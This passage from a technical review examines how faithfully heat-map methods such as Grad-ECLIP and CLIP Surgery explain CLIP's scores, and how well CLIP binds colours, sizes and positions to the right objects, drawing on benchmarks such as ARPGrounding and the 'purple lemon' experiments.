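The fence is as bright in the "bicycle" map as the horse is in the "horse" map when each map has its own scale. If the "bicycle" map is put on the "horse" map's scale, the fence reaches only 0.20, which a viewer would probably dismiss as noise.

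The last row is the most misleading. Subtracting the empty map leaves 0.01 on the fence and nothing elsewhere, and stretching turns that 0.01 into a single bright patch on a dark picture. The map looks cleaner, as though CLIP had located a bicycle precisely. For "horse", the same subtraction leaves 0.18 on the horse, so on a shared scale the fence would be one eighteenth as bright. Subtracting the empty map is therefore safe only if the maps are then shown on the same scale.

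Stretched maps can also cause errors in later steps. Li and colleagues use theirs to guide the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object when given a few points on it. They treat every point with a value above 0.8 as part of the object. The highest value on a stretched map is always 1, so any prompt yields at least one such point, even if the object is absent. They evaluated the outlines only for labels that applied to the image.

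It is less clear how Zhao and colleagues coloured their Grad-ECLIP maps. Their main text describes enlarging each map to the size of the picture but gives no colour scale, so the blank map for "white" has two possible explanations. If they scaled each map's values separately, even a tiny positive value would have become fully bright, so every patch must have been at zero and the map contained no positive evidence at all. If several maps shared a scale, "white" may have had a positive response too weak to see.

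Grad-ECLIP can also measure how much each word of a caption contributes to the score. Zhao and colleagues do state the scale for these word values, which they rescale so that the top word in each sentence gets 1. Even an entirely wrong caption would therefore have a word with an importance of 1.

### Removing pixels and pointing at objects

A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that matter to the model. Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion and insertion on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting where the map is brightest, and CLIP classifies what remains after each step. If the map is faithful, accuracy should drop quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty picture in the same order, and accuracy should rise quickly. Both tests run for 100 steps, each covering 0.5% of the pixels. Each test's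 score is its average accuracy over the steps, and the overall measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

The table also includes the pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the named object. The results are for ViT-B/16 with the true class as the prompt, and deletion and insertion are scored by top-1 accuracy.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
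|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 |

Grad-ECLIP's lead over CLIP Surgery comes from deletion, as the two are practically equal on insertion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first pixels deleted aren't necessarily the most important ones. These even values help when the task is to cover the object, and CLIP Surgery's maps overlap better with the object's true outline than Grad-ECLIP's do (0.347 against 0.287, where 1 is a perfect overlap).

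Grad-CAM's negative result looks worse than it is. The tests stop when half the pixels have changed, so the deletion picture always keeps at least half of its pixels and the insertion picture never has more than half. Removing and adding pixels in random order would presumably give a negative result too, but the comparison doesn't include this useful baseline.

In the table, raw attention, which is the same for every prompt, does worst on all four measures. Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights depend only on the image, and leaving them out worsens the faithfulness score by 0.019 and pointing-game accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Most of Grad-ECLIP's success on ImageNet therefore comes from the part that depends on the prompt, while the spatial weights mainly clean up the background and the edges of the object.

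With whole captions, the advantage over raw attention is less consistent. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on COCO photographs and measured how often CLIP still found the right image for a caption. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.033, CLIP Surgery −0.037, raw attention −0.046 and Grad-CAM −0.069. When CLIP had to find the right caption for an image instead, CLIP Surgery did worse than raw attention (−0.061 against −0.038). So a map that changes with the prompt is not always a better guide to CLIP's choice than one that ignores it.

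These tests don't show that the maps are faithful for absent objects, because the prompts are class names and real captions. A second ImageNet run used the class that CLIP predicted, which must sometimes be wrong, but its averages don't separate those cases. The tests also don't measure how bright a map is overall. Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels by brightness, and the pointing game uses only the position of the brightest one, so dimming a whole map by a factor of a hundred wouldn't change its scores.

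The pointing game can't work for an absent object, because there is no region to hit. One could adapt deletion by tracking the matching score of the false prompt instead of classification accuracy. Zhao and colleagues already use the matching score this way in one example, a picture of a dog with a frisbee. If the horses support the score for "white horse", covering them should lower that score more than covering an equal area elsewhere.

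They also tested whether people can use the maps to predict CLIP's scores, which is closer to what a reader does with a doubtful prompt. The 34 participants saw ten images with two captions each and guessed which caption would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone guessed without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 also appears to be one-sided, since a two-sided test with the reported t-value (1.904, with 33 degrees of freedom) would give about 0.07.

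### A comparison on paintings

Other comparisons rank the methods in a similar order but test the same kind of prompt. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) compared seven map methods, not including Grad-ECLIP, on two collections of paintings. Schneider drew a box around each map's largest bright region and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the area the two covered together. CLIP Surgery was correct in 52.3% of cases on one collection and 28.8% on the other, compared with 26.8% and 13.9% for Grad-CAM. LeGrad, another gradient-based method, came second on both with 43.8% and 27.2%, but it ran on a different version of CLIP, so its results don't isolate the effect of the method.

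Schneider tried brightness thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported the best result for each method, so the cutoff for "bright" in this comparison can differ between methods. This is fair for locating an object known to be present, but someone who doesn't know whether the object is there has no true box to use in choosing the threshold.

The two collections would have allowed a test of prompts that name absent objects. They contain 1,845 pictures with annotated boxes and 3,801 that Schneider lists as negative, apparently because they show none of the annotated things. The evaluation covers nearly 2,000 pictures, so it seems to have left the negative ones out. Running the same prompts on them would have shown how often each method produces a confident-looking region when the named object is absent.

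Schneider also asked 33 people to mark the region for a term in a painting and then rank the seven maps by how well they matched it. The rankings agreed closely for "flower" in a Monet (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) and hardly at all for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician (0.13). "Lustful" has no obvious region, and no method stood out as the best for it. The maps people prefer aren't necessarily faithful, however.

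The methods produced different heat maps for "thief" in a painting of the crucifixion. Two weakly highlighted both thieves beside Christ, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no stable visual concept for the word, but differences between the methods and between the versions of CLIP could also explain the disagreement. A reader who saw only one of these maps would have no reason to doubt it.

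Cui and Fan propose a stricter standard, that the quality of a map should track the model's performance. In one experiment they took CLIP with a single head in its last attention layer and adjusted the attention weights step by step to raise the matching score. Maps that multiplied each attention weight by its gradient improved along with the score. Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights did not change, because the method computes them from queries and keys, which the experiment did not alter. The standard is appealing for prompts that name absent objects, since a poor match should produce an unconvincing map. But Cui and Fan judged the improvement by eye, and the text whose score they raised fitted the image.

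### Controls to ask for

Before reading anything into a highlight for an absent object, it is worth asking for four controls on the same photograph.

- **An empty prompt.** If the highlighted region is just as bright for the empty text, the prompt probably didn't cause the highlight. A difference is only weak evidence that it did, because the empty text is an unusual input that differs from "bicycle" in more than its meaning.
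- **An unrelated prompt.** "Teapot" and "violin" have the same form as "bicycle" and are just as absent. If they also highlight the fence, then the fence responds to names of objects in general. Several such words are better than one, since they show how much the maps vary by chance.
- **A shared scale.** The maps for the doubtful prompt, the controls and one true prompt should all use the same colour scale, with its values printed beside it. This works only within one method, since the raw values of Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery measure different things.
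- **A second method.** It should work on a different principle and do well on a true prompt for the same image. Grad-CAM would be a poor choice for ViT-B/16, because its disagreement would mean little. Covering the highlighted region and scoring the prompt again is a good alternative that needs no second map, although the cover itself can affect the score, so it should be tried on other regions too.

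## "Brown dog" beside a black dog: which attributes CLIP can locate

In a photograph of a brown dog and a black dog, the noun "dog" fits both animals, but the colour word fits only one. If swapping "brown" for "black" moves the bright area from one dog to the other, the colour word must have caused the move. The photographs for "white horse" could not test this, because a map that stayed on all the horses could mean either that CLIP found no white one or that colour words have little effect on its maps in any picture.

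CLIP's maps do follow colour words to some extent. They follow size words much less, and position words hardly at all.

### One photograph, two prompts

Zeng, Huang and colleagues, in *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding*, introduced a benchmark for this in 2024, called ARPGrounding. They built it from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,249 photographs with boxes around the objects and notes on their attributes and relations. Each of the 11,425 samples consists of a photograph, two boxed objects and a text for each object. There are three kinds of sample:

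- 6,632 attribute samples, with two objects of the same kind that differ in an attribute, such as a brown dog and a black dog.
- 370 relation samples, with two objects of the same kind that stand in different relations to a third thing. "Dog on sofa" and "dog beside sofa" would be such a pair.
- 4,423 priority samples, where both texts name the same two things but have different subjects. For "pot behind dog", the map should favour the pot.

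Two objects with different attribute labels can still have the same attributes. Of two fluffy white dogs, one may be labelled only "white" and the other only "fluffy". Zeng and colleagues therefore used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to keep only pairs whose labels were of the same type, such as two colours.

To score a sample, they average each map's values inside each box. Let act(M, H) be the average of map H inside box M. The sample counts as correct only if

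act(M_brown, H_brown) > act(M_black, H_brown) and act(M_black, H_black) > act(M_brown, H_black)

where H_brown is the map for "brown dog" and M_brown is the brown dog's box. A map that ignores the text is the same for both prompts. It can't be brighter on the brown dog and brighter on the black dog at once, so it scores zero on every sample. If the two maps picked a dog independently and at random, both would be right in ½ × ½ = 25% of samples.

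A score below 25% therefore suggests that the two maps tend to highlight the same object. Suppose a model cannot distinguish colours and its two maps highlight the same dog 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the maps highlight different dogs and match the prompts half the time by chance, so the model scores 10%. If the maps always highlighted different dogs, it would score 50% by chance. Measuring how well a model distinguishes attributes would also require the share of samples in which the two maps are swapped.

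If the score is s, at most (1 + s)/2 of the texts have the right map, because a failed sample has the right map for at most one of its two texts.

The test is also strict, because a sample passes only if the effect of the colour word outweighs whatever makes one dog brighter in the maps for both prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, the map for "brown dog" averages 0.70 on the brown dog and 0.50 on the black one, and the map for "black dog" averages 0.60 and 0.50. Changing the colour word halves the gap between the dogs, but the sample still fails because the brown dog is brighter in both maps.

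### CLIP's results on ARPGrounding

The table gives the percentage of correct samples.

| Model | Attribute | Relation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP | 42.8 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| ALBEF | 61.3 | 29.2 | 14.9 |
| METER | 43.7 | 26.5 | 38.4 |
| BLIP2 | 23.5 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned by Zeng and colleagues | 44.6 | 13.2 | 21.3 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned by Zeng and colleagues | 66.3 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

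By the formula above, CLIP's map favours the right object for at most 71% of the attribute texts, 55% of the relation texts and 56% of the priority texts. For relations and priority, even these upper limits are only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Poor maps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the matching score and set negative results to zero. They call this Grad-CAM, although it omits Grad-CAM's averaging over positions. On three ordinary collections of phrases, the brightest point of CLIP's map fell on the right object in 57% to 75% of cases, against 11% to 27% for random points. So the maps can locate a named object reasonably well, and problems arise when two objects share the name.

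We would expect these low relation and priority scores if the matching score mostly adds up words. "Pot behind dog" and "dog in front of pot" contain the same two nouns, so their maps should look similar. In one of the paper's examples, the map for "pot behind dog" falls on the dog. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried a picture of a dog behind a flower pot. The map for "a dog" concentrated on the snout, paws and face, but they found that CLIP appeared unable to locate relational language.

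ALBEF, METER and BLIP2 combine text and image inside the network, which CLIP doesn't do. This seems to help on relations, where all three beat CLIP by a wide margin, but BLIP2 does much worse than CLIP on attributes. Zeng and colleagues also tested GLIP and Grounding DINO, two detectors trained on boxed objects, which draw a box for the text and so need no heat map. The best version got 47.0% on attributes, 13.8% on relations and 25.7% on priority. Difficulty with "brown dog" beside a black dog is evidently not limited to CLIP or to heat maps.

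To improve the maps, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 83,517 photographs, each with two descriptions of different objects. The loss multiplies the two descriptions' maps position by position and averages the result, so it falls when the maps overlap less. The priority score nearly doubled. The relation score rose by only four percentage points, or 15 of the 370 samples, and the attribute score rose by less than two points.

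These gains are hard to interpret because pushing the maps apart can raise the score without teaching CLIP which description belongs to which object. The attribute gain looks especially doubtful because in one of their control runs, where both descriptions in a training pair referred to the same object, the attribute score rose even more, to 45.7%, while the priority score fell to 5.6%. Getting better at choosing captions evidently doesn't have to improve the map either. Two other CLIP variants, TSVLC and DAC, had done well at choosing between captions that differ in such details, but they scored 42.9% and 42.6% on attributes, practically the same as plain CLIP.

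### Colour first, size and position last

Zeng and colleagues also split the attribute samples by type and looked at single texts, for which guessing gives 50%. The models did relatively well on colour and material, worse on actions and states, and worst on size. Zeng and colleagues suggest size is hard because a large object far from the camera can look small.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar order with Grad-ECLIP on 50 images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. For each prompt, such as "red object", "rubber object" or "left object", they outlined the matching objects to make a true mask. They compared each map with its mask on five measures. The last three rows are distances, so lower is better. The optimal transport distance measures how far the map's brightness would have to move to match the mask, and the two divergences compare the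 map and the mask as distributions.

| Measure | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.577 | 0.465 | 0.276 |
| Correlation | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Optimal transport distance | 0.0085 | 0.0084 | 0.0090 | 0.0093 | 0.0356 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 2.02 | 2.10 | 3.14 | 4.30 | 5.04 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.386 | 0.533 |

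The correlations are all below 0.05, which fits badly with a cosine similarity of 0.665. If the correlation of 0.042 is correct, the map for a colour accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the mask. The ranking would then only order five results that are all close to failure.

But the two rows can't both be ordinary measures over all the pixels. For a mask that covers a share p of the picture, the cosine similarity c and a positive correlation r have to satisfy

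c² ≤ p + r²(1 − p)

The values for colour give a p of at least 0.44, so objects of one colour would have to fill at least 44% of the picture, far more than they do in a typical CLEVR scene. The bound is approximate because the table averages over many maps, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. Zhao and colleagues probably computed one of the two measures in some other way, so neither is a safe absolute measure of how well CLIP locates colours.

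Colour, shape and material rank above size and location on all five measures. The order within each group is less certain. Material beats shape on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shape is slightly ahead of colour on the optimal transport distance, and size and location are nearly tied on correlation.

The cosine row also needs a baseline, because a map that ignores the attribute can score well. If a map covered every object evenly and nothing else, its cosine similarity with the mask would be √s, where s is the share of the total object area that has the attribute. CLEVR has two materials and eight colours. If half of the object area is rubber, this map scores 0.71 for "rubber object", which is higher than the 0.577 that Zhao and colleagues report for material. If a quarter of the area is red, it scores 0.50 for "red object", well below the 0.665 they report for colour. Real maps cover objects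 unevenly and include some background, so the true baseline is probably lower. It could be measured using the map for the plain prompt "object". Even so, the evidence that the attribute word affects where the map highlights is stronger for colour than for material.

Zhao and colleagues tested position more directly by describing the object on the left as "sphere", "left sphere" and "left". Adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the map's similarity to the true mask. In one example scene, the maps for "small cube" and "cube" also differed little, as did those for "left red thing" and "red".

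Zhao and colleagues suggest that attributes with a concrete appearance contribute more to the matching score than comparative ones. A red sphere is red whatever is next to it, but whether it is "small" or "left" depends on the rest of the scene. They found a related pattern in the 1,000 most frequent words of a set of COCO captions. People's ratings of how concrete each word is account for 32% of the variation in its average importance to the score, while word frequency had no obvious relationship with importance. But they had to count frequencies in OpenWebText, which contains web pages rather than image captions, so a word's rarity in CLIP's own training data could still affect its importance.

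Colour's advantage over other attributes may not extend to every colour. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on simple images of an object against a background. CLIP linked colours to the object and the background correctly when both were chromatic (such as red) or both were achromatic (white, grey or black). When one was chromatic and the other achromatic, CLIP didn't assign the achromatic word to the part it described. The test had CLIP choose among colour labels and didn't use heat maps, but it suggests that "black dog" beside a brown dog, or "white horse" on green grass, is harder for CLIP than "red" beside "blue".

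### Wrong numbers

An older experiment shows that training can make the map depend on a word that CLIP had largely ignored. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) gives relevancy maps, another kind of heat map, for a picture of five stars among other objects, with the numbers from "two" to "six" as prompts. The original CLIP highlighted all types of object in the picture whichever number was in the prompt. A fine-tuned version focused on the stars for "five" but not for the other numbers.

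The fine-tuning trained CLIP to score a true caption higher than one with the number changed, such as "six dogs" for a picture of three. On 540 test images with nine possible numbers each, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 75.9%. When the researchers trained on the same counting images without the false captions, accuracy reached 44.3%. The maps come from one picture, so they illustrate the change but don't measure how common it is.

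### Attributes in newer models

Recent work on CLIP-style models mostly tests attributes in a region that the researchers have already marked. The usual benchmark is FG-OVD, which *Is CLIP the main roadblock for fine-grained open-world perception?* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) adapted for CLIP. Each boxed object comes with a true caption and several false ones that change some of its attributes. The model chooses from 11 captions for most attributes, 8 for patterns and 3 for transparency. According to *FG-CLIP* (2025), the hard version changes one attribute word, while the trivial version uses unrelated texts.

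*FG-CLIP 2* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new models on this benchmark. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the true caption scored highest. Guessing among the 11 captions would give 9.1%.

| Model | Image encoder | Hard | Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 12.0 | 58.5 |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 15.4 | 38.8 |
| Meta CLIP 2 | ViT-H/14 | 16.5 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | ViT-So/16 | 26.0 | 87.4 |
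| FG-CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 48.4 | 89.7 |
| FG-CLIP 2 | ViT-L/16 | 55.5 | 92.5 |

Meta CLIP 2 is much newer and larger than the original CLIP and does far better on unrelated texts, but it is barely better at detecting one wrong attribute. FG-CLIP and FG-CLIP 2 improve much more on this, after training on boxed regions and on false captions with changed attributes. FG-CLIP 2's training paired each region with one true text and ten false ones, almost the same format as the test, so some of the gain may come from training on this task. FG-CLIP 2 still picks a false caption for more than four in ten objects, even though it doesn't have to locate them.

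CLIP scores near chance on the hard version partly because of where the features come from. *FG-CLIP* describes using the known box to extract the region's features from the model's dense patch features, and CLIP's final patch tokens match text poorly. Bianchi and colleagues instead cropped the object and gave the crop to CLIP as a whole picture. With ViT-B/16, the true caption then ranked 2.98 on average among 11 captions, compared with 6 for random guessing. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but CLIP clearly picks up something about attributes when the object fills the picture.

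Bianchi and colleagues then tested whether the vectors contain more information than the cosine uses. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of each, first on COCO captions and then on FG-OVD. The average rank of the true caption improved to 1.46 with both layers and to 1.57 with the text layer alone. LABCLIP's linear transformation of the text vectors provides similar evidence. However, training both layers on FG-OVD reduced the share of COCO photographs matched to a correct caption from 48.0% to 37.1%. Some of the improvement in rank could also come from learning which captions look altered, since a changed attribute may be implausible for its object. Training the same layers with the images shuffled would show how much.

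An unchanged heat map doesn't mean that CLIP failed to encode the attribute, because the information may still be in the vectors. Grad-ECLIP and the maps in ARPGrounding explain the cosine similarity, so they don't show information in the vectors that the cosine doesn't reflect.

### When the map doesn't change

Suppose someone adds a modifier to a prompt, sees the same map as before, and wants to conclude that the attribute is absent. How much the map supports this depends on how often it would have changed if the attribute had been present. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

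P(unchanged | absent) / P(unchanged | present)

For "left sphere", the map seems to stay the same even when there is a sphere on the left. Both probabilities and their ratio are then close to 1, so an unchanged map is useless as evidence. For a colour, suppose (again with invented figures) that the map stays the same in 90% of pictures without the colour and in 30% of pictures where one of several objects has it. The ratio is 3, so an unchanged map would be weak evidence of absence.

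Even for colours, this works only if the attribute applies to some of the objects and not others. In a photograph where every horse is brown, "brown horse" should give the same map as "horse". "White horse" also gives almost the same map, even though none of the horses is white. A fair test of whether "white" changes the map therefore needs photographs with a white horse beside a brown one.

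## "Green square" and "purple lemon": attributes taken from another object

If a white dog stands beside a brown horse, the prompt "white horse" names a colour and an animal that are both in the picture, but the colour belongs to the dog. The false colour therefore matches part of the image, which it didn't when nothing in the photograph was white. Experiments with such prompts found that the heat map can cover both objects and that the false phrase can score higher than the true one.

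### The map for "a green square"

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues gave CLIP ViT-L/14 an image of a red square and a green circle. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the green circle for the prompt "a green circle", but highlighted both shapes for "a green square". They interpret this as a binding failure in which CLIP detects the colour and the shape separately and responds to each partial match, when it should have suppressed both.

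As with "white horse", the map may still be accurate, because each shape matches one of the words and may raise the score. Comparing it with maps for "green" and "square" alone would show whether it is roughly their sum, and a map for "a blue triangle" would show how much of the highlighting appears regardless of the prompt.

The evidence is also thin. It consists of a few example maps, with no count of how often the same thing happens on other images. And it is unclear which quantity the maps explain, because the paper describes the gradient as taken from the prompt's probability in one passage and from its matching score in the next. If p_t is the softmax probability of prompt t among several prompts u, then

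∂p_t/∂A = k·p_t·(∂S_t/∂A − Σ_u p_u ∂S_u/∂A)

where k is CLIP's learned scale and A the layer's activations. A map based on this gradient shows what favours the prompt over its competitors, so it depends on which competitors are in the list. If "a green circle" and "a green square" were the only two prompts, their gradients would be exact opposites, and no patch could be bright on both maps. Both maps highlight the green circle, so either the list was longer or the gradient came from the score.

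### Neurons that respond to several features

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues propose that binding fails because individual neurons in the image encoder respond to several features at once, which they call superposition. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", its activity doesn't show which of the two is present.

To look for such neurons, they made 500 synthetic images, each with one to five objects. The objects vary in shape (five options), colour (six) and position (five), which gives 16 features. They then recorded the 1,024 output neurons of the MLP in each of the encoder's 24 blocks, 24,576 neurons in all. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each feature occurred in them. Dividing each count by the total gives the neuron's affinity a_i for feature i, and the entropy of the affinities measures how selective the neuron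 is:

entropy = −Σ_i a_i log a_i

A low value means a few features dominate. One of the most selective neurons, number 563 in block 16, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. On test images, it was most active around those shapes and fairly inactive when the image contained only a triangle.

This procedure favours neurons with several preferences. If every object has one shape, one colour and one position, each type of feature makes up a third of the counts. In images with one object each, a neuron that responded only to red would have an affinity of 1/3 for red and 1/15 for each shape and position, with an entropy of about 2.17 (using natural logarithms). A neuron that responded only to a red square in the centre would have three affinities of 1/3 and an entropy of about 1.10. The second neuron would rank as far more selective and count as responding to several features, although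 binding requires neurons like this, which respond to one specific combination. Neuron 563 is better evidence, because an object can't be both a circle and a square. But a neuron that confuses two shapes doesn't by itself attach a colour to the wrong one.

To connect shared neurons with errors, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues computed a superposition score for each pair of features over the 1,000 most selective neurons. The score adds each neuron's affinities for the two features, so it doesn't require any neuron to respond to both. Suppose again that each image has one object. The score would be about 394 if 500 neurons responded only to red and the other 500 only to squares. It would also be about 394 if all 1,000 responded to both, with red objects of any shape in half of each neuron's top images and squares of any colour in the other half. Multiplying the two affinities before summing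 would have given about 20 in the first case and 39 in the second.

Pairs with higher superposition scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's image vectors and to produce more misclassifications. The paper calls this a weak correlation that needs further investigation, though its conclusion describes superposition as a key bottleneck. It counts an image as misclassified if the image's vector lies nearest to the average vector of the wrong feature. This measures confusion between features, such as red and pink, rather than binding errors, such as giving the square's colour to the circle.

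The maps aren't evidence for the shared-neuron account either. An encoder with one neuron only for green and another only for squares would also highlight both shapes for "a green square" if the score added their contributions.

### The colour of the lemon

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured the scores in a larger experiment with 494 images. Each image combined photographs of two different kinds of fruit or vegetable, such as a lemon and an eggplant, side by side on a white background. They completed the prompt "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with each of five colours (red, yellow, purple, green and orange) and took the highest-scoring sentence as CLIP's answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

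CLIP was right 92.9% of the time when the picture had one object, but only 1.1% of the time when it had two. In 93.2% of the two-object cases, it gave the colour of the other object. (A figure caption says 80%, but the paper's table and discussion both fit the higher number.) CLIP also scored "purple lemon" higher than "yellow lemon" when those were the only two labels. The main results come from a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and Yamada and colleagues report consistent results with Vision Transformers.

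A failure to bind can't by itself explain an accuracy of 1.1%. If CLIP recognised yellow and purple but had no information about which was the lemon's colour, it should have been right about half the time, so something makes the false colour score higher.

Yamada and colleagues call this the concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats the image and the text as two unordered collections of concepts and favours the text that covers more of the image. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" leaves the eggplant unmentioned. "Purple" is strongly associated with eggplants, so "purple lemon" partly covers the eggplant as well. When they added the names of the fruit and vegetables to the possible answers, CLIP tended to choose a name over a colour, which supports the idea that "purple" was standing in for "eggplant".

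Adding word vectors, as in the "white horse" calculation, produces the same bias. The score for a colour and a fruit is then

(S_lemon + S_colour) / √(2 + 2c)

where c is the cosine between the two word vectors. Suppose that "lemon" scores 0.25 with the photograph and that "yellow" and "purple" both score 0.20, since both colours are visible. "Yellow" is presumably closer to "lemon" than "purple" is, so let c be 0.8 for yellow and 0.6 for purple. (All these numbers are invented.)

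- "yellow lemon": 0.45 / √3.6 ≈ 0.237
- "purple lemon": 0.45 / √3.2 ≈ 0.252

The false phrase "purple lemon" scores higher than "yellow lemon" because "yellow" adds little beyond what "lemon" already contributes. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, "purple lemon" would get a probability of about 81%. If there were no eggplant and "purple" scored only 0.15, the score for "purple lemon" would drop to 0.224, below that of "yellow lemon".

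Yamada and colleagues didn't test that last case directly. Their prompt for single photographs uses "the object" instead of the fruit's name, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as in the number of objects. Asking for the colour of "the lemon" in photographs of a lemon alone would separate the two effects.

### Red lemons and green eggplants

If the bias comes from associations between objects and colours, it should disappear when the colours are unusual. Yamada and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, and removed the bad images by hand. CLIP identified the colour of a single object about 80% of the time. With two objects, it gave the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. Recolouring the original photographs produced a similar pattern.

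This is close to what we would expect from a model that recognises both colours but can't assign them to the right objects. In the formula above, "red" and "green" are probably about equally far from "lemon", so neither has an advantage. Binding seems to fail in both cases, but with natural colours the association also pushes the score towards the wrong answer. The much worse result with natural colours therefore doesn't mean that CLIP binds them less well.

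The bias persisted when Yamada and colleagues moved or resized the objects, reduced the prompt to the object and the colour, or changed "is" to "is not". It also appeared when they tested parts of objects instead of colours, using 356 images and prompts such as "In this picture, the plant has ...". They then examined 100 wrong answers CLIP gave about colour on a standard set of questions about photographs, and attributed roughly half to the same bias. In one of these, CLIP called a banana black in a picture that also contained black-and-white portraits. The count depends on their judgement of each image, so it only roughly estimates how common the problem is in ordinary photographs.

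*ABE-CLIP* (2025) gives another example from a photograph, in which "blue vintage car" outscores the true "green vintage car".

### Models that read the image and text together

Yamada and colleagues repeated the test with natural colours on other types of model. BLIP and BLIP-2 can each score a text in three ways: with a cosine, as CLIP does; with a matching module that processes the image and the text together; or as a caption that the model generates word by word. OFA only generates text. The bias score in the table is

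(share with the other object's colour − share correct + 1) / 2

so 1 means that the model always names the other object's colour, and 0.5 means that it names the two colours equally often.

| Model and method | Correct colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.961 |
| BLIP, cosine | 8.6% | 87.9% | 0.896 |
| BLIP, matching | 12.3% | 84.1% | 0.859 |
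| BLIP, captioning | 43.8% | 47.1% | 0.516 |
| BLIP-2, cosine | 13.8% | 84.0% | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33.0% | 62.7% | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 35.9% | 55.8% | 0.599 |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.386 |
| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.111 |

The comparisons within BLIP and BLIP-2 are the most useful, because OFA differs from CLIP in much more than its scoring method. In both BLIP and BLIP-2, cosine similarity shows the strongest bias and captioning the weakest. A larger image encoder doesn't reduce the bias much, as the bias score stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 for CLIP versions of very different sizes.

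A low bias score doesn't prove that a model can bind, because a model that knew lemons are yellow could answer correctly without looking at the photograph. Yamada and colleagues found this problem when they added a network that combines CLIP's image and text outputs and trained it on questions about photographs. With CLIP itself frozen, the bias score on natural colours fell from 0.961 to 0.371. But on unnatural colours, this model was right only 21.6% of the time and named the other object's colour in 7.7% of cases, so about 71% of its answers were colours that neither object had. They conclude that it had mostly learned which colours objects usually have. OFA's 85.5% could also reflect such knowledge, since that test used natural colours.

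### Whether the encoders record which colour goes where

CLIP may be unable to assign the colours because its image and text vectors don't contain information about which colour belongs to which object, in which case the encoders need retraining. Or the vectors may contain this information in a form that the cosine doesn't use, and a small correction to the comparison might be enough.

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues favour the first explanation for the image side. They generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and had CLIP choose among five labels. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the options were the correct label "red cube", the swapped labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two random labels. On three groups of images with different combinations of colour and shape, CLIP was right 27.0%, 7.2% and 31.4% of the time.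 When the image showed a single object and the wrong labels were random, it was right at least 92% of the time.

A model that recognised all the colours and shapes, but not which go together, could rule out most random labels and would be right about 33% of the time, so 33% is a better baseline here than the usual chance level of 20%. Two of the three results are near 33%. The third, 7.2%, comes from a group that contains only brown cubes and green cylinders, so a preference for particular word combinations could have lowered it. In 98.5% of CLIP's errors, either the colour or the shape was wrong, but not both.

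Lewis and colleagues tested whether a better text encoder would help by keeping CLIP's image vectors fixed and training several other text models to match them. These models combine words by explicit rules, some of which take word order or grammatical roles into account. None did much better than chance on new combinations, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's representation of the visual world is poorly suited to binding.

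But new combinations make the test harder in a way that has little to do with the image vectors. Suppose a test picture shows a red cube and a blue cylinder. In training, "red cube" and "blue cylinder" were never right answers, but the swapped labels "red cylinder" and "blue cube" were. A model that had learned which labels tend to be right would choose a swapped one. This probably explains why a fine-tuned CLIP scored 86.9% on the training combinations and only 0.25% on the last group of new ones, far below chance.

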